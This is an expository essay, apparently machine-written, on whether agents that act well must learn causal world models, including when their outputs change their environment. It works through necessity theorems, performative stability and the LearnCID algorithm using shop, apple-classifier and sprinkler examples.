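# Must a competent agent learn an accurate causal model when its own outputs change its environment?

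## The claim that competent agents must learn causal models, and why feedback matters

A causal model of a system predicts what happens when something outside the system changes one of its parts. A barometer falls before a storm, so a table of past readings is enough to forecast rain, but predicting that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain takes a causal model. Whether an agent can act well without such a model is an old question in control theory and artificial intelligence. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under stated conditions, agents that adapt to many changes in their surroundings need such a model to act well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the same, under its own conditions, for agents that can reach many goals. Both results take the rules of the environment as given.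 Yet a credit score, a traffic forecast or an economic policy can change how people behave, and so change the environment it was designed for. Must a competent agent still learn an accurate causal model when its own outputs change its environment?

A competent agent whose outputs change its environment does not, in general, have to learn an accurate causal model. It must have learned one if it does well, without further practice, across a wide enough range of changes or goals in an environment with fixed rules, even if it influences that environment through those rules. This conclusion weakens when the rules themselves change in response to the agent. The agent can then settle on behaviour that looks best on the data it generates, yet be quite wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently. It can also reach good behaviour through repeated retraining, using feedback from the environment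 in place of predictions from a model. How much the agent must know then depends on the standard of competence, and under the weaker standards it can be very little.

### Basic terms

Take the owner of a sandwich shop near a railway station, who decides each morning whether to prepare a large batch or a small one. The weather and the trains affect how many people pass the door, and the number of passers-by affects how busy lunch will be. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, attach to each variable its probabilities given its direct causes, and the result is a causal model, in the form that statisticians call a causal Bayesian network. The probability of a whole day is a product with one factor per variable:

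$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable $i$. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when the railway company closes the station. To predict the effect, one deletes the factor for that variable, puts in the new value and leaves every other factor alone.

The owner's policy is her rule for choosing a batch based on what she can see, such as the weather forecast. Its regret is the difference between the best available policy's expected profit and its own, $\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$, where $U$ is profit, $\pi$ is her policy and $\pi^*$ is the best one. A known shift is a change she hears about before she chooses, such as when a notice on the platform announces that the station will close tomorrow. She adapts zero-shot if she picks the right batch on the first morning of the closure, and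 by retraining if she needs a week of trial and error to find it.

Richens and Everitt consider only known shifts, which makes their result stronger. Adapting to an announced change is easier than adapting to one the agent has to detect, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

### What a necessity theorem proves

A thermostat needs little information about its environment to keep a room warm, because it just turns up the heater whenever the temperature drops. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat then cools the room, and the colder the room gets, the more cooling it calls for. Its success depended on the mechanisms around it staying the same. To keep succeeding after such rewirings, an agent would have to track what each mechanism does.

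Necessity theorems make this precise. Let $\Sigma$ be a family of shifts or goals, and treat the agent as a function that maps each $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$ to a policy $\pi_\sigma$. If the regret of $\pi_\sigma$ is small for every $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$, then someone who can query that function can compute from it an approximate model of the environment, and the approximation improves as the regret falls. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) identifies this common form in the theorems of 2024 and 2025.

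Suppose two candidate environments call for clearly different choices under some shift in $\Sigma$. No single choice does well in both, so a competent agent's choice rules one of them out. If $\Sigma$ contains enough shifts to separate every pair of candidates, the agent's choices rule out every candidate except the true environment and those close to it.

In the sandwich shop example, we can calculate the owner's implied probabilities from her decisions, without asking her for them. Suppose a large batch earns 100 on a busy day and loses 20 on a quiet one, while a small batch earns 40 either way. The large batch is better exactly when the probability of a busy day is above one half. We tell the owner that with probability $q$ the police will close the street, which guarantees a quiet day, and ask for her decision at each value of $q$. If she switches to the small batch at $q=0.375$, then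 $0.625\,p=0.5$, where $p$ is the probability of a busy lunch on an ordinary day, so her choices imply $p=0.8$. We then ask the same question with the station closing instead of the street. If she switches at $q=0.5$, then $0.5\times0.8+0.5\,p'=0.5$, where $p'$ is the probability that a day without trains is busy, so she acts as if $p'=0.2$.

We can trust these numbers only because the owner is competent. If a day without trains actually had a 0.3 probability of being busy, the right switching point would be $q=0.6$. An owner who switched at 0.5 would then choose the wrong batch whenever $q$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and would lose up to 6 a day. A test that tolerates a regret of 6 cannot distinguish the two beliefs, which is also why the theorems recover only an approximate model from an imperfect agent.

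Later work loosened the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the 2024 result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required low regret only on average, rather than on every task, and allowed for agents that randomise. Both Nayebi and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also cover agents that see only part of their environment. All these results still depend on the family of tests. As Nayebi observes, no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. If the station never closes, and nobody asks the owner what she would do if it did, her belief about days without trains can be anything.

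### Whether the model is inside the agent

The sandwich shop calculation used only the owner's choices. Richens and Everitt generalize this by calling a competent policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that whoever has one can work out the other. An agent could meet that description with a long list of stored responses, without ever consulting a model when it decides.

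We have good reason to object to the phrase "world model", because it ordinarily describes a mind's structure, in which one part stands for the world and other parts query it. The theorems concern behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in decision theory is a close parallel. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function, but such a person need not have a utility function in her head or calculate with it. The extraction procedure also starts from a list of variables that the investigator supplies. It returns the causal relations that the behaviour implies among those variables, and the agent may represent its surroundings in very different terms, or hardly at all. Levine likewise notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the extracted model internally. Researchers also use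 the term in several ways. According to Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, they apply it to predictive models, learned simulators and video generators, and some regard even a bare policy as containing a model implicitly. In the broadest useful sense, a world model is any model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and a causal model is one kind.

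The objection is sound, but if the information is in the policy, it must still have come from the training data or from assumptions built into the learner. Richens and Everitt conclude that where neither could have supplied it, the agent cannot be competent in the sense that the theorem requires.

Claims about the inside of an agent need other evidence. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activations contained a representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. A theorem that makes assumptions about memory can also constrain an agent's internal state. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that is not told which environment it is in. If two environments require incompatible actions in the same state, and the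 agent must pass through that state to behave well, then the agent's memory in that state must differ between the two environments.

The good regulator theorem, the best-known ancestor of these results, left an even wider gap between behaviour and mechanism. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved only that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a device that merely copies the state would meet this condition. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, later proved a version that covers every good regulator, but in their version an observer attributes the model to the regulator, and the model may be trivial.

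### Three ways an output can matter

The number of sandwiches on the counter doesn't affect how many people walk past. Richens and Everitt call this kind of task unmediated, because the owner's decision affects her profit but not the other factors that determine it. Labelling photographs is also unmediated, since the label doesn't change which animal is in the picture.

Suppose she must also decide whether to put a board out on the pavement. The board draws people in, and their number affects her profit. This is a mediated task, because her decision affects her profit by changing the environment. The rules are still fixed. On a given day, with a given crowd in the street, the board has the same effect regardless of when or how often she usually puts it out. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, assumes fixed probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$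 for the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$.

Then she starts halving her prices at two o'clock on quiet days. Regular customers notice and begin to come at two on wet days. Noon sales on a rainy Tuesday fall, although the weather is no worse than before and she has done nothing different that morning. Her customers are responding to her policy, the rule by which she acts. The environment has become policy-dependent, so its probabilities need the policy as a subscript, $P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)$. Rewards can depend on the policy in the same way. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which neither the probabilities nor the rewards depend on the policy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) attributes the dependence to other actors,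 including people, institutions and algorithms, that observe the deployed policy and adapt to it.

Whether a task counts as mediated or as having a policy-dependent environment depends on the choice of variables. If the state includes customers' expectations, the way they respond to past discounts becomes another fixed rule. This redescription is fair, but it is of limited use to an owner who cannot observe expectations and has tried only one pricing rule.

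The difference is serious for a necessity theorem. The extraction procedure combines the agent's answers to many questions, and in a fixed environment all the answers concern the same set of probabilities. In a policy-dependent environment, each policy the agent might deploy has its own set, and the agent may have experience of only one. The known shifts in the theorems also come from outside, like the closure of the station, whereas a policy-dependent environment shifts because of the agent. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that real settings usually mix the two kinds of shift.

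### Stable and optimal

The usual vocabulary for environments that react comes from the theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, founded. A performative effect is the change in outcomes that a prediction or policy itself causes. The distribution map collects these effects in one function,

$$\mathcal{D}:\Theta\to\Delta(\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Y}),$$

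which takes each model $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ to the probability distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that it itself produces:

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})).$$

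It is performatively optimal if it is the best of all models once each faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

The data are fixed across candidates in the condition for stability but change with each candidate in the condition for optimality. If the distribution map is constant, the two conditions coincide. The definitions also apply to policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stable policy as one that remains optimal in the environment it induces.

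A sign on a shop door that gives the expected wait shows how a stable prediction can differ from an optimal one. Suppose that when the sign reads $\theta$ minutes, the actual wait averages $10-\theta/2$ minutes, because a longer posted wait deters some customers. Suppose also that the variance of the wait is six times its average, and that the sign is judged by its mean squared error. A sign that reads 6⅔ is stable because the wait then averages 6⅔ minutes too, and no other number would fit the observed waits better. Its error is 40, all of it from the variance. A sign that reads 7⅓ lowers the average wait to 6⅓ minutes. It overstates the average by one minute, which adds 1 to the error, but the variance falls to 38, so the total error is 39, the lowest any sign can achieve.

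*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. An owner who believed that customers ignore the sign would also post 6⅔, and the waits she recorded would match it. Retraining would not correct her mistake, because when it converges, it converges to a stable point. Her records give one point on the line that relates posted waits to actual waits, but not the line's slope. Verifying that a sign is optimal is harder than verifying that it is stable, because records made under one sign generally do not show how well another would have performed.

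### What to ask of each case

An agent's competence can be judged by different standards. Low regret across a whole family of shifts is a demanding one. Performative optimality requires a policy that no other policy would outperform, while performative stability requires only that the agent have no reason to change its policy given the data that policy produces.

Whether an agent needs a causal model depends on whether it adapts zero-shot or by retraining. If the owner adjusts her batch as soon as she reads the notice on the platform, she must already know how trains affect her lunch trade. If she instead adjusts it week by week, she needs only her receipts to guide each change.

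An observer can use the owner's answers about many possible closures to calculate how busy she expects a day without trains to be, but cannot tell from the sign showing 6⅔ whether she thinks anyone reads it.

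## A classifier whose guess does not affect the answer

A packing house photographs every apple, and a classifier guesses from the picture whether the core is rotten. The guess has no effect on the core, so it cannot change the right answer. Suppose 30% of cores are rotten, and a brown spot appears on 80% of rotten apples and 10% of sound ones. A classifier that calls an apple rotten exactly when it has a spot is then right 87% of the time, and no other rule based on the spot does better. It needs only the correlation between spots and rot, and its score would be the same whichever of the two caused the other.

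Now suppose a worker paints a brown spot on every apple in a crate, and we tell the classifier. If rot causes spots, 30% of the cores are still rotten, and the best guess for every apple is "sound". If spots caused rot, 77% of the cores would be rotten, and the best guess would be "rotten". Records from ordinary crates fit both accounts equally well. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to such a shift involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, which data from a single environment generally cannot solve without further assumptions. Their theorems show how much an agent must have learned if it copes with every shift in a very large set.

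### The diagram and the shifts

Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. Circles stand for the environment's variables, a square for the agent's decision and a diamond for its utility, which here is the classifier's score. In the packing house, arrows run from storage conditions to the core, from the core to the spot, and from both the core and the guess to the score. A dashed arrow from the spot to the guess shows that the classifier can observe the spot. The agent chooses the probabilities for its decision, and the environment fixes the rest. The diagram must include every common cause of its variables, but the agent need not observe them all, and here the classifier does not observe the storage conditions.

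The shifts are local interventions, each of which replaces a variable's value $v_i$ with some function of it, $f(v_i)$, whatever the other variables are doing. Painting every apple is one example, with a constant function. Moving every object in an image ten pixels to the left is another. Richens and Everitt avoid more general interventions because these can presuppose the answer. An instruction to make rot depend on spots, for instance, creates a loop if spots already depend on rot, and the observer does not yet know whether they do. Local interventions make sense on any graph, and so do mixtures of them, which apply intervention $\sigma_i$ with probability $p_i$:

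$$P(v\mid\sigma^*)=\sum_i p_i\,P(v\mid\sigma_i).$$

The theorems rest on two main assumptions. One is that the task is unmediated, so no variable lies downstream of the decision and upstream of the utility:

$$\mathrm{Desc}_D\cap\mathrm{Anc}_U=\varnothing.$$

The other assumption, domain dependence, is that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. If the packing house gave the classifier a point for every guess of "sound", right or wrong, no shift would change its best guess, and an observer could learn nothing about apples from its guesses. Together, the two assumptions guarantee that no single decision is best in every state of the environment, so an observer can always find a shift that changes what a competent agent does.

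### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 concerns a perfect agent, which chooses an optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that satisfy the assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph over all variables upstream of the utility, and its probabilities. Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to $\delta$ under each shift. An observer can then recover an approximate model, in which the error in each probability is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly for small $\delta$. Theorem 3 is the converse. The causal model is enough to compute an optimal policy for any shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables, while an approximate model is enough to compute a policy with small regret. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts.

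"Almost all" means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of probabilities and utilities that define an environment. If we drew an environment at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. In Richens and Everitt's example of an exception, the utility equals the decision plus a random quantity $Y$, and another variable $X$ controls only the spread of $Y$. Shifting $X$ never changes the expected utility, so it never changes the decision. The example is not ideal, because the largest decision is always best, so domain dependence already rules it out.

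A shop's rent is a better example. It reduces profit by the same amount whatever the owner decides to stock, so her stocking decisions reveal nothing about the rent or its causes. This requires an exact coincidence among the utilities, and the set of utility functions where it occurs has zero volume, but people often write reward functions with such terms. Near-coincidences also matter when the agent is imperfect, because it can have small regret without learning about a variable that barely affects which decision is better.

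### Recovering a probability from a guess

For a simple version of the proof, hide the picture, so that the classifier has to guess from what it knows about the crate. It scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let $Y=1$ stand for a rotten core, which has probability 0.3 in the ordinary store. With probability $q$ the next apple comes from that store, and with probability $1-q$ it comes from a crate in which every core is rotten. The classifier knows $q$. The probability of rot is then

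$$P(Y=1)=0.3q+(1-q)=1-0.7q.$$

The apple is almost certainly rotten when $q$ is near 0 and probably sound when $q$ is 1. The best guess switches from rotten to sound at $q=5/7$, where $1-0.7q=0.5$.

An observer who does not know the 0.3 can run the calculation backwards. If the unknown probability of rot in the ordinary store is $p$, then $q(1-p)=0.5$ at the switching point, so

$$p=1-\frac{1}{2q}=1-\frac{7}{10}=0.3.$$

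To find the switching point, the observer repeatedly draws $q$ at random between 0 and 1 and records each guess. A perfect classifier guesses "rotten" in about five trials out of seven.

The same method works for any utility function. Let $\Delta_0$ be the advantage of one decision over the other in the environment with the forced answer, and $\Delta_1$ its expected advantage in the environment under study. Because expected utility changes linearly with $q$, the switching point is

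$$q_{\text{crit}}=\left(1-\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_0}\right)^{-1}.$$

In the apple example $\Delta_0=1$ and $\Delta_1=0.3-0.7=-0.4$, which again gives 5/7. The observer has to know the utility function to use this formula. If correctly calling a rotten apple "rotten" had twice the utility of correctly calling a sound one "sound", the best guess would be "rotten" whenever the probability of rot exceeded one third, and a switch at 5/7 would imply that only one apple in fifteen was rotten. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this condition. An agent may have learned a goal that matches its training objective in the training environments but differs from it elsewhere, and the theorem covers only agents that perform well on the stated utility function under every shift.

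Regret makes the implied probability of rot less precise. A classifier with a regret of up to 0.05 may make either guess when their expected scores differ by no more than 0.05, which happens for $q$ between about 0.68 and 0.75. Its switching point can lie anywhere in that range, so the implied probability of rot can be anything from 0.26 to 0.33. At a regret of 0.1, the implied probability can be anything from 0.22 to 0.36, a range about twice as wide.

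*Proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a step-by-step account of the proof on the forum LessWrong, identifies three further conditions that the argument for imperfect agents appears to use without stating. The agent must not randomise, it must switch cleanly from one decision to the other, and its regret must be small in each situation it can observe, not just on average. The clean switch matters least in this example, because however erratically the classifier guesses between 0.68 and 0.75, the share of "rotten" guesses over all values of $q$ still falls in that range. The condition on regret matters more, because if only one apple in a hundred had a spot, a classifier could be wrong about every spotted apple and lose just 0.01 on average, yet its guesses about spotted apples would be useless as evidence.

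### From the answer to its causes

A classifier could encode the 0.3 base rate without representing any causes. To learn whether storage affects rot, the observer fixes the storage conditions and repeats the test. Suppose that with all the apples in dry storage, the classifier switches at $q=0.625$, which implies that 20% of cores are rotten. With all of them in damp storage, "rotten" is already the best guess, so mixing in more rotten apples never changes it. The observer mixes in sound apples instead, and a switch at $q=5/6$ implies that 60% of cores are rotten. Changing the storage changed the rate of rot, so the graph needs an arrow from storage to rot.

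These answers also show how common damp storage is. If a fraction $s$ of apples normally come from damp storage, then $0.6s+0.2(1-s)=0.3$, so $s$ is one quarter. The observer learns this only from the classifier's guesses about cores, even though the classifier has never seen the storeroom.

Richens and Everitt recover the whole graph this way, starting with the direct causes of the utility, which they can read off the utility function. Each variable further up affects the utility along a path whose probabilities they have already recovered, so a new switching point gives them an equation with one unknown. If the new variable has many possible values, they use a local intervention to merge them into two, so there is still only one unknown. To find the variable's direct causes, they vary one candidate at a time, hold everything else fixed and check whether the variable's probabilities change.

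The spot needs a different test, because it affects the score only through the guess. The observer now lets the classifier see the apple. The apple comes with probability $q$ from a crate where every core is rotten and spots form naturally, and with probability $1-q$ from a crate where every core is sound and every apple has a painted spot. For an apple with a spot, "rotten" is the better guess when $0.8q>1-q$, or $q>5/9$. If the classifier switches its guess at 5/9, the observer can infer that a rotten core produces a spot with probability 0.8.

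Friedl and colleagues calculate that errors accumulate, so the error in a variable's overall probability grows with the regret multiplied by the number of variables that feed into it. The method can also miss weak causes. If damp storage raised the share of rotten cores only from 20% to 22%, a classifier with a regret of 0.05 would not reveal it, because its guesses about dry storage would be compatible with any share from 16% to 24%. Richens and Everitt add an arrow only when two such ranges do not overlap, so their recovered graph may lack some arrows but contains no false ones.

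### A simulation with 1,000 environments

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, a causal arrow between them in a random direction, random probabilities and a random utility function. The simulated agent chose between two decisions. It picked at random if the worse one was within the permitted regret, and otherwise took the better one. The algorithm was given the utility function and the agent's decisions under interventions, but no observations of the hidden variables.

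They measured regret as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. Even with 30% regret, the algorithm found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, whereas choosing the arrow's direction at random would be right half the time. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

This is good evidence that the extraction works even when the agent is fairly error-prone, at least in very small environments. Richens and Everitt computed the agent's decisions from the true model and then added mistakes, so their result provides no evidence about what trained classifiers learn.

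### Announced shifts

The classifier in all these tests knows which crates it might be facing. Richens and Everitt use this setup, and rule out retraining, to isolate what an agent must know beforehand. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment with random decisions on them, so must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about the weather and learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. A capable system stops repeating "no wind" and infers the wind from the other instruments.

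Real agents are seldom told about such shifts. A companion post on LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem's agent perceives interventions through a kind of sense organ outside the causal graph. Even an agent with no inputs, like the classifier without its picture, responds to a change in the crates, and the post concludes that this is a poor model of an agent. One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment that the set-up is unnatural, but said that unannounced shifts are harder still. A footnote in the paper explains that if an agent does well without being told about a shift, we can announce the shift and let the agent ignore it, so the theorem still applies.

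The reply is valid, but it covers fewer agents than it seems to. A crate of rotten apples that all have spots looks identical to a crate of sound apples that all have painted spots. A classifier that isn't told about the paint must treat the two crates alike, so it will be wrong at least half the time on one of them, while the best policy for each crate is always right. No such classifier can have low regret across the full set of shifts, so the theorem does not apply to it. More photographs would not help. The classifier would need some apples cut open, and learning from those would be retraining. To be useful for agents that have to detect shifts themselves, a theorem would need to be limited to shifts that leave some visible trace.

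### The size of the required set

The full set of shifts is enormous because mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables. The agent must do well in every version of its environment, including versions that will never occur. It must also cope when the observer hides some of its inputs. With twenty two-valued variables, finding one variable's causes can mean fixing the other nineteen in every combination, about half a million in all. The regret bound applies to each shift separately, so a classifier that failed badly on one would fall outside the theorem. Nayebi, whose own theorems need low regret only on average, calls this worst-case condition much stronger.

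Ordinary classifiers fall far short of this standard. A model with 87% accuracy on one packing house's apples has shown competence in only one environment, and it can reach that accuracy using just the correlation between spots and rot. Even without feedback, an agent is forced to learn a causal model only when it must perform well across a broad range of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a smaller set of shifts to have learned part of the model. This fits the apple example, where a classifier that copes with painted spots must treat them as irrelevant to the core but need not have learned anything about damp storerooms.

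All the apple calculations used the same probability of rot for both guesses, which is legitimate because neither guess affects the core. When a decision changes the environment, each option has its own probabilities. Richens and Everitt said they expected their theorems to extend to this case, because the assumption of an unmediated task "does not play a major role beyond simplifying the proofs". Ceriscioli and Mohan took up the case a year later.

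## A controller whose decision changes what it is judged on

Suppose the packing house puts every apple that the classifier calls rotten into a reject bin, where rot spreads from one apple to the next. A week later a worker cuts all the apples open and scores the guesses. The guess now affects whether it turns out to be right. Hide the picture again, and write $d=1$ for a guess of "rotten" and $d=0$ for "sound". On the day of the inspection the core is rotten with probability

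$$P(Y=1\mid d)=a+e\,d,$$

where $a$ is the rate of rot outside the bin and $e$ is what the bin adds. A guess of "rotten" is right with probability $a+e$, and a guess of "sound" with probability $1-a$. The gain from guessing "rotten" instead of "sound" is therefore

$$(a+e)-(1-a)=2a+e-1.$$

Only the sum $2a+e$ matters to the choice, so very different bins can call for the same guess.

| Bin | $a$ | $e$ | Score for "sound" | Score for "rotten" | Gain from "rotten" |
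|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spreads rot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Refrigerated | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Known shifts do not separate these bins. A local intervention on a variable with two values can leave it alone, flip it, or force it to 0 or 1. If a mixture does these things with probabilities $p_{\text{leave}}$, $p_{\text{flip}}$, $p_0$ and $p_1$, the gain becomes

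$$(p_{\text{leave}}-p_{\text{flip}})(2a+e-1)+p_1-p_0,$$

and $a$ and $e$ still appear only as $2a+e$. The best guess is the same for all three bins under every mixture, and so is the cost of getting it wrong. If the observer mixes in crates of rotten apples as before, the classifier switches at $q=5/7$ whichever bin it faces. The old formula then returns a rot probability of 0.3, which is just the average of the rates inside and outside the bin.

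The classifier doesn't need an accurate model of its own influence either. If it treated the bin as harmless when the bin actually doubled the rate of rot, it would still have zero regret under all of these shifts. The mistake would show up in a record of its scores, since "sound" would be right 80% of the time instead of 70%, but the extraction procedure uses only its choices.

The LessWrong post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* shows where the original argument fails. The proof compares two decisions against a single distribution over the environment, which neither decision can alter. The bin example has two distributions, one for each guess, but each switching point still gives only one equation. The companion post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the assumption of an unmediated task "pretty major", which is true at least in this example.

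### Changing the reward

Now give the classifier one point for every core that turns out rotten, whatever it guessed, and charge it $c$ points each time it says "rotten". Its reward is $Y-c\,d$, and the gain from saying "rotten" is

$$(a+e-c)-a=e-c.$$

If the charge $c$ starts negative, as a subsidy, and rises slowly, a competent classifier stops outputting "rotten" when $c$ passes $e$, the amount the bin adds to the rate of rot. If it stops at $c=0.2$, then $e=0.2$, and $2a+e=0.6$ gives $a=0.2$.

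This reward would not have been enough by itself, because $a$ cancels. More generally, let $w_d=U(d,1)-U(d,0)$ be the amount by which a rotten core raises the reward after decision $d$. Under mixtures of local interventions, the best decision depends on the environment only through

$$w_1(a+e)-w_0\,a.$$

Any single reward of this kind gives the observer at most one equation in two unknowns. Two rewards with different ratios of $w_1$ to $w_0$ can determine both unknowns.

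Changing $c$ goes beyond the original test, which shifts only the environment and keeps the utility function fixed. But this distinction depends partly on how one draws the diagram. If the charge were a price that varied from day to day, it would be a variable in the environment, and setting it would be an ordinary local intervention. An agent that coped with every price would have to know $e$.

### The sprinkler

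A reward of the form $Y-c\,d$ suits a garden sprinkler better than a packing house. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a May 2025 workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, uses a sprinkler to illustrate a mediated task. A controller sees the month and decides whether to run the sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. Wet grass raises the controller's reward, and using water lowers it. The decision therefore affects the reward directly, through the water used, and indirectly, through the grass.

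We can infer from a controller's choices what probability of rain it acts on. Suppose wet grass adds 1 to its score and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3. Rain always wets the grass. On a day without rain, the grass stays dry unless the sprinkler runs, which wets it with probability 0.8. If it rains in June with probability $r$, running the sprinkler gains $0.8(1-r)-0.3$ on average. Now suppose we tell the controller that tomorrow will be an ordinary June day with probability $q$, and that otherwise it will certainly rain. The average gain is then $0.8\,q(1-r)-0.3$. A controller that runs the sprinkler only when $q$ is above 0.5 acts as if $r=0.25$.

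The observer needs the 0.8 for this calculation. Someone who thought the sprinkler never failed would see the same switch at 0.5 and conclude that it rains on 40% of June days. Rain matters to the controller only through the grass, and the controller's own decision affects the grass too, so the observer cannot infer how often it rains without knowing what the sprinkler does.

### How LearnCID works

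Ceriscioli and Mohan call their algorithm LearnCID, after the causal influence diagrams that it reconstructs. The observer starts with a complete list of variables, the reward function and the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. The diagram must again include all common causes, and no two causal effects may cancel exactly. The algorithm then works backwards from the reward:

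1. Begin with the direct causes of the reward, leaving out any that the decision directly affects.
2. Take one variable, $X$, and choose a path of arrows from it to the reward along which every other variable's probabilities are already available.
3. Fix the variables that are not on the path, and use the agent's switching points to recover the probabilities and direct causes of $X$, as Richens and Everitt do. Put any newly found causes in the queue of variables to study.
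4. When the queue is empty, turn to any variables that can affect the reward only through what the agent observes.

For step 3, let $x$ and $x'$ be the two values that $X$ can take after merging. Let $\beta(x)$ be the advantage of one decision over the other when $X=x$, and $\beta(x')$ the advantage when $X=x'$. The switching point gives the average advantage $\Delta_1$, as it did for the apples. Since $\Delta_1$ is an average of the two advantages weighted by their probabilities,

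$$P(x\mid pa_X)=\frac{\Delta_1-\beta(x')}{\beta(x)-\beta(x')}.$$

In the paper's worked example, a decision directly affects a variable $B$, and the observer wants to know whether $B$ affects another variable, $A$. The agent earns 1 when its decision matches $A$ and 0 otherwise. With $B$ fixed at 0, it switches at $q=5/7$, so $\Delta_1=-0.4$. The advantages are $-1$ for $A=0$ and $1$ for $A=1$, which gives

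$$P(A=0\mid B=0)=\frac{-0.4-1}{-1-1}=0.7.$$

With $B$ fixed at 1, the same procedure gives 0.1. The probability has changed, so $B$ is a cause of $A$.

The reject bin fits this pattern if we add a variable for whether an apple is in it. The observer announces that every apple will go into the bin, whatever the classifier says, and later that none will. Under either announcement the guess no longer affects the core, so the task is unmediated again and the old method works, giving a rot probability of 0.4 inside the bin and 0.2 outside. LearnCID can analyze everything further along the chain by cutting the decision's influence at its first step in this way. But fixing that first variable also hides how it responds to the decision, so the observer still cannot tell from the classifier's choices how reliably an apple that it calls rotten ends up in the bin.

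### What the observer already knows

The workshop version deals with this gap by assuming that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else directly causes them, and their probabilities given their direct causes. It also assumes that the observer knows what the agent sees and how all these variables are connected. LearnCID's output leaves out the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. Ceriscioli and Mohan had made much the same assumption about what the observer knows in an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025).

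This assumption is a strong one when the diagram is small. In the sprinkler example it covers all the arrows, because the controller sees the month, the sprinkler affects the grass, and rain is the grass's other cause. LearnCID only has to find the probability of each month and the probability of rain in each month.

The assumption is also stronger than the sprinkler example needs. An observer could check the controller's effect on the grass, the 0.8, by setting the weather to either drought or rain and varying the odds between them, since the controller would switch when the chance of drought was $0.3/0.8=0.375$. But no test with this reward would reveal the grass's baseline, which is how often dew wets it on a dry day if the sprinkler stays off. With the packing house's scoring rule, an observer could learn only a mixture of the baseline and the controller's effect.

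Two other assumptions restrict the result. The first is that the decision affects the reward directly. If water were free and the controller cared only about wet grass, it would need to know that the sprinkler makes the grass wetter, but not by how much, so the amount could not be inferred from its choices. Ceriscioli and Mohan also assume that no single decision is best for every state of the variables the reward depends on. The sprinkler example seems to violate this, because once the grass is fixed as wet or dry, running the sprinkler only wastes water. The same applies to any action that lowers the reward in itself and is useful only for its effects, and many control problems involve such actions. The June calculation avoids the difficulty by forcing rain and letting the grass respond, so a weaker assumption would probably be enough.

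The workshop version proves that if the observer knows the reward function and the decision's immediate effects, and the other assumptions hold, a perfect agent's choices determine the remaining arrows and probabilities upstream of the reward. Ceriscioli and Mohan described the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

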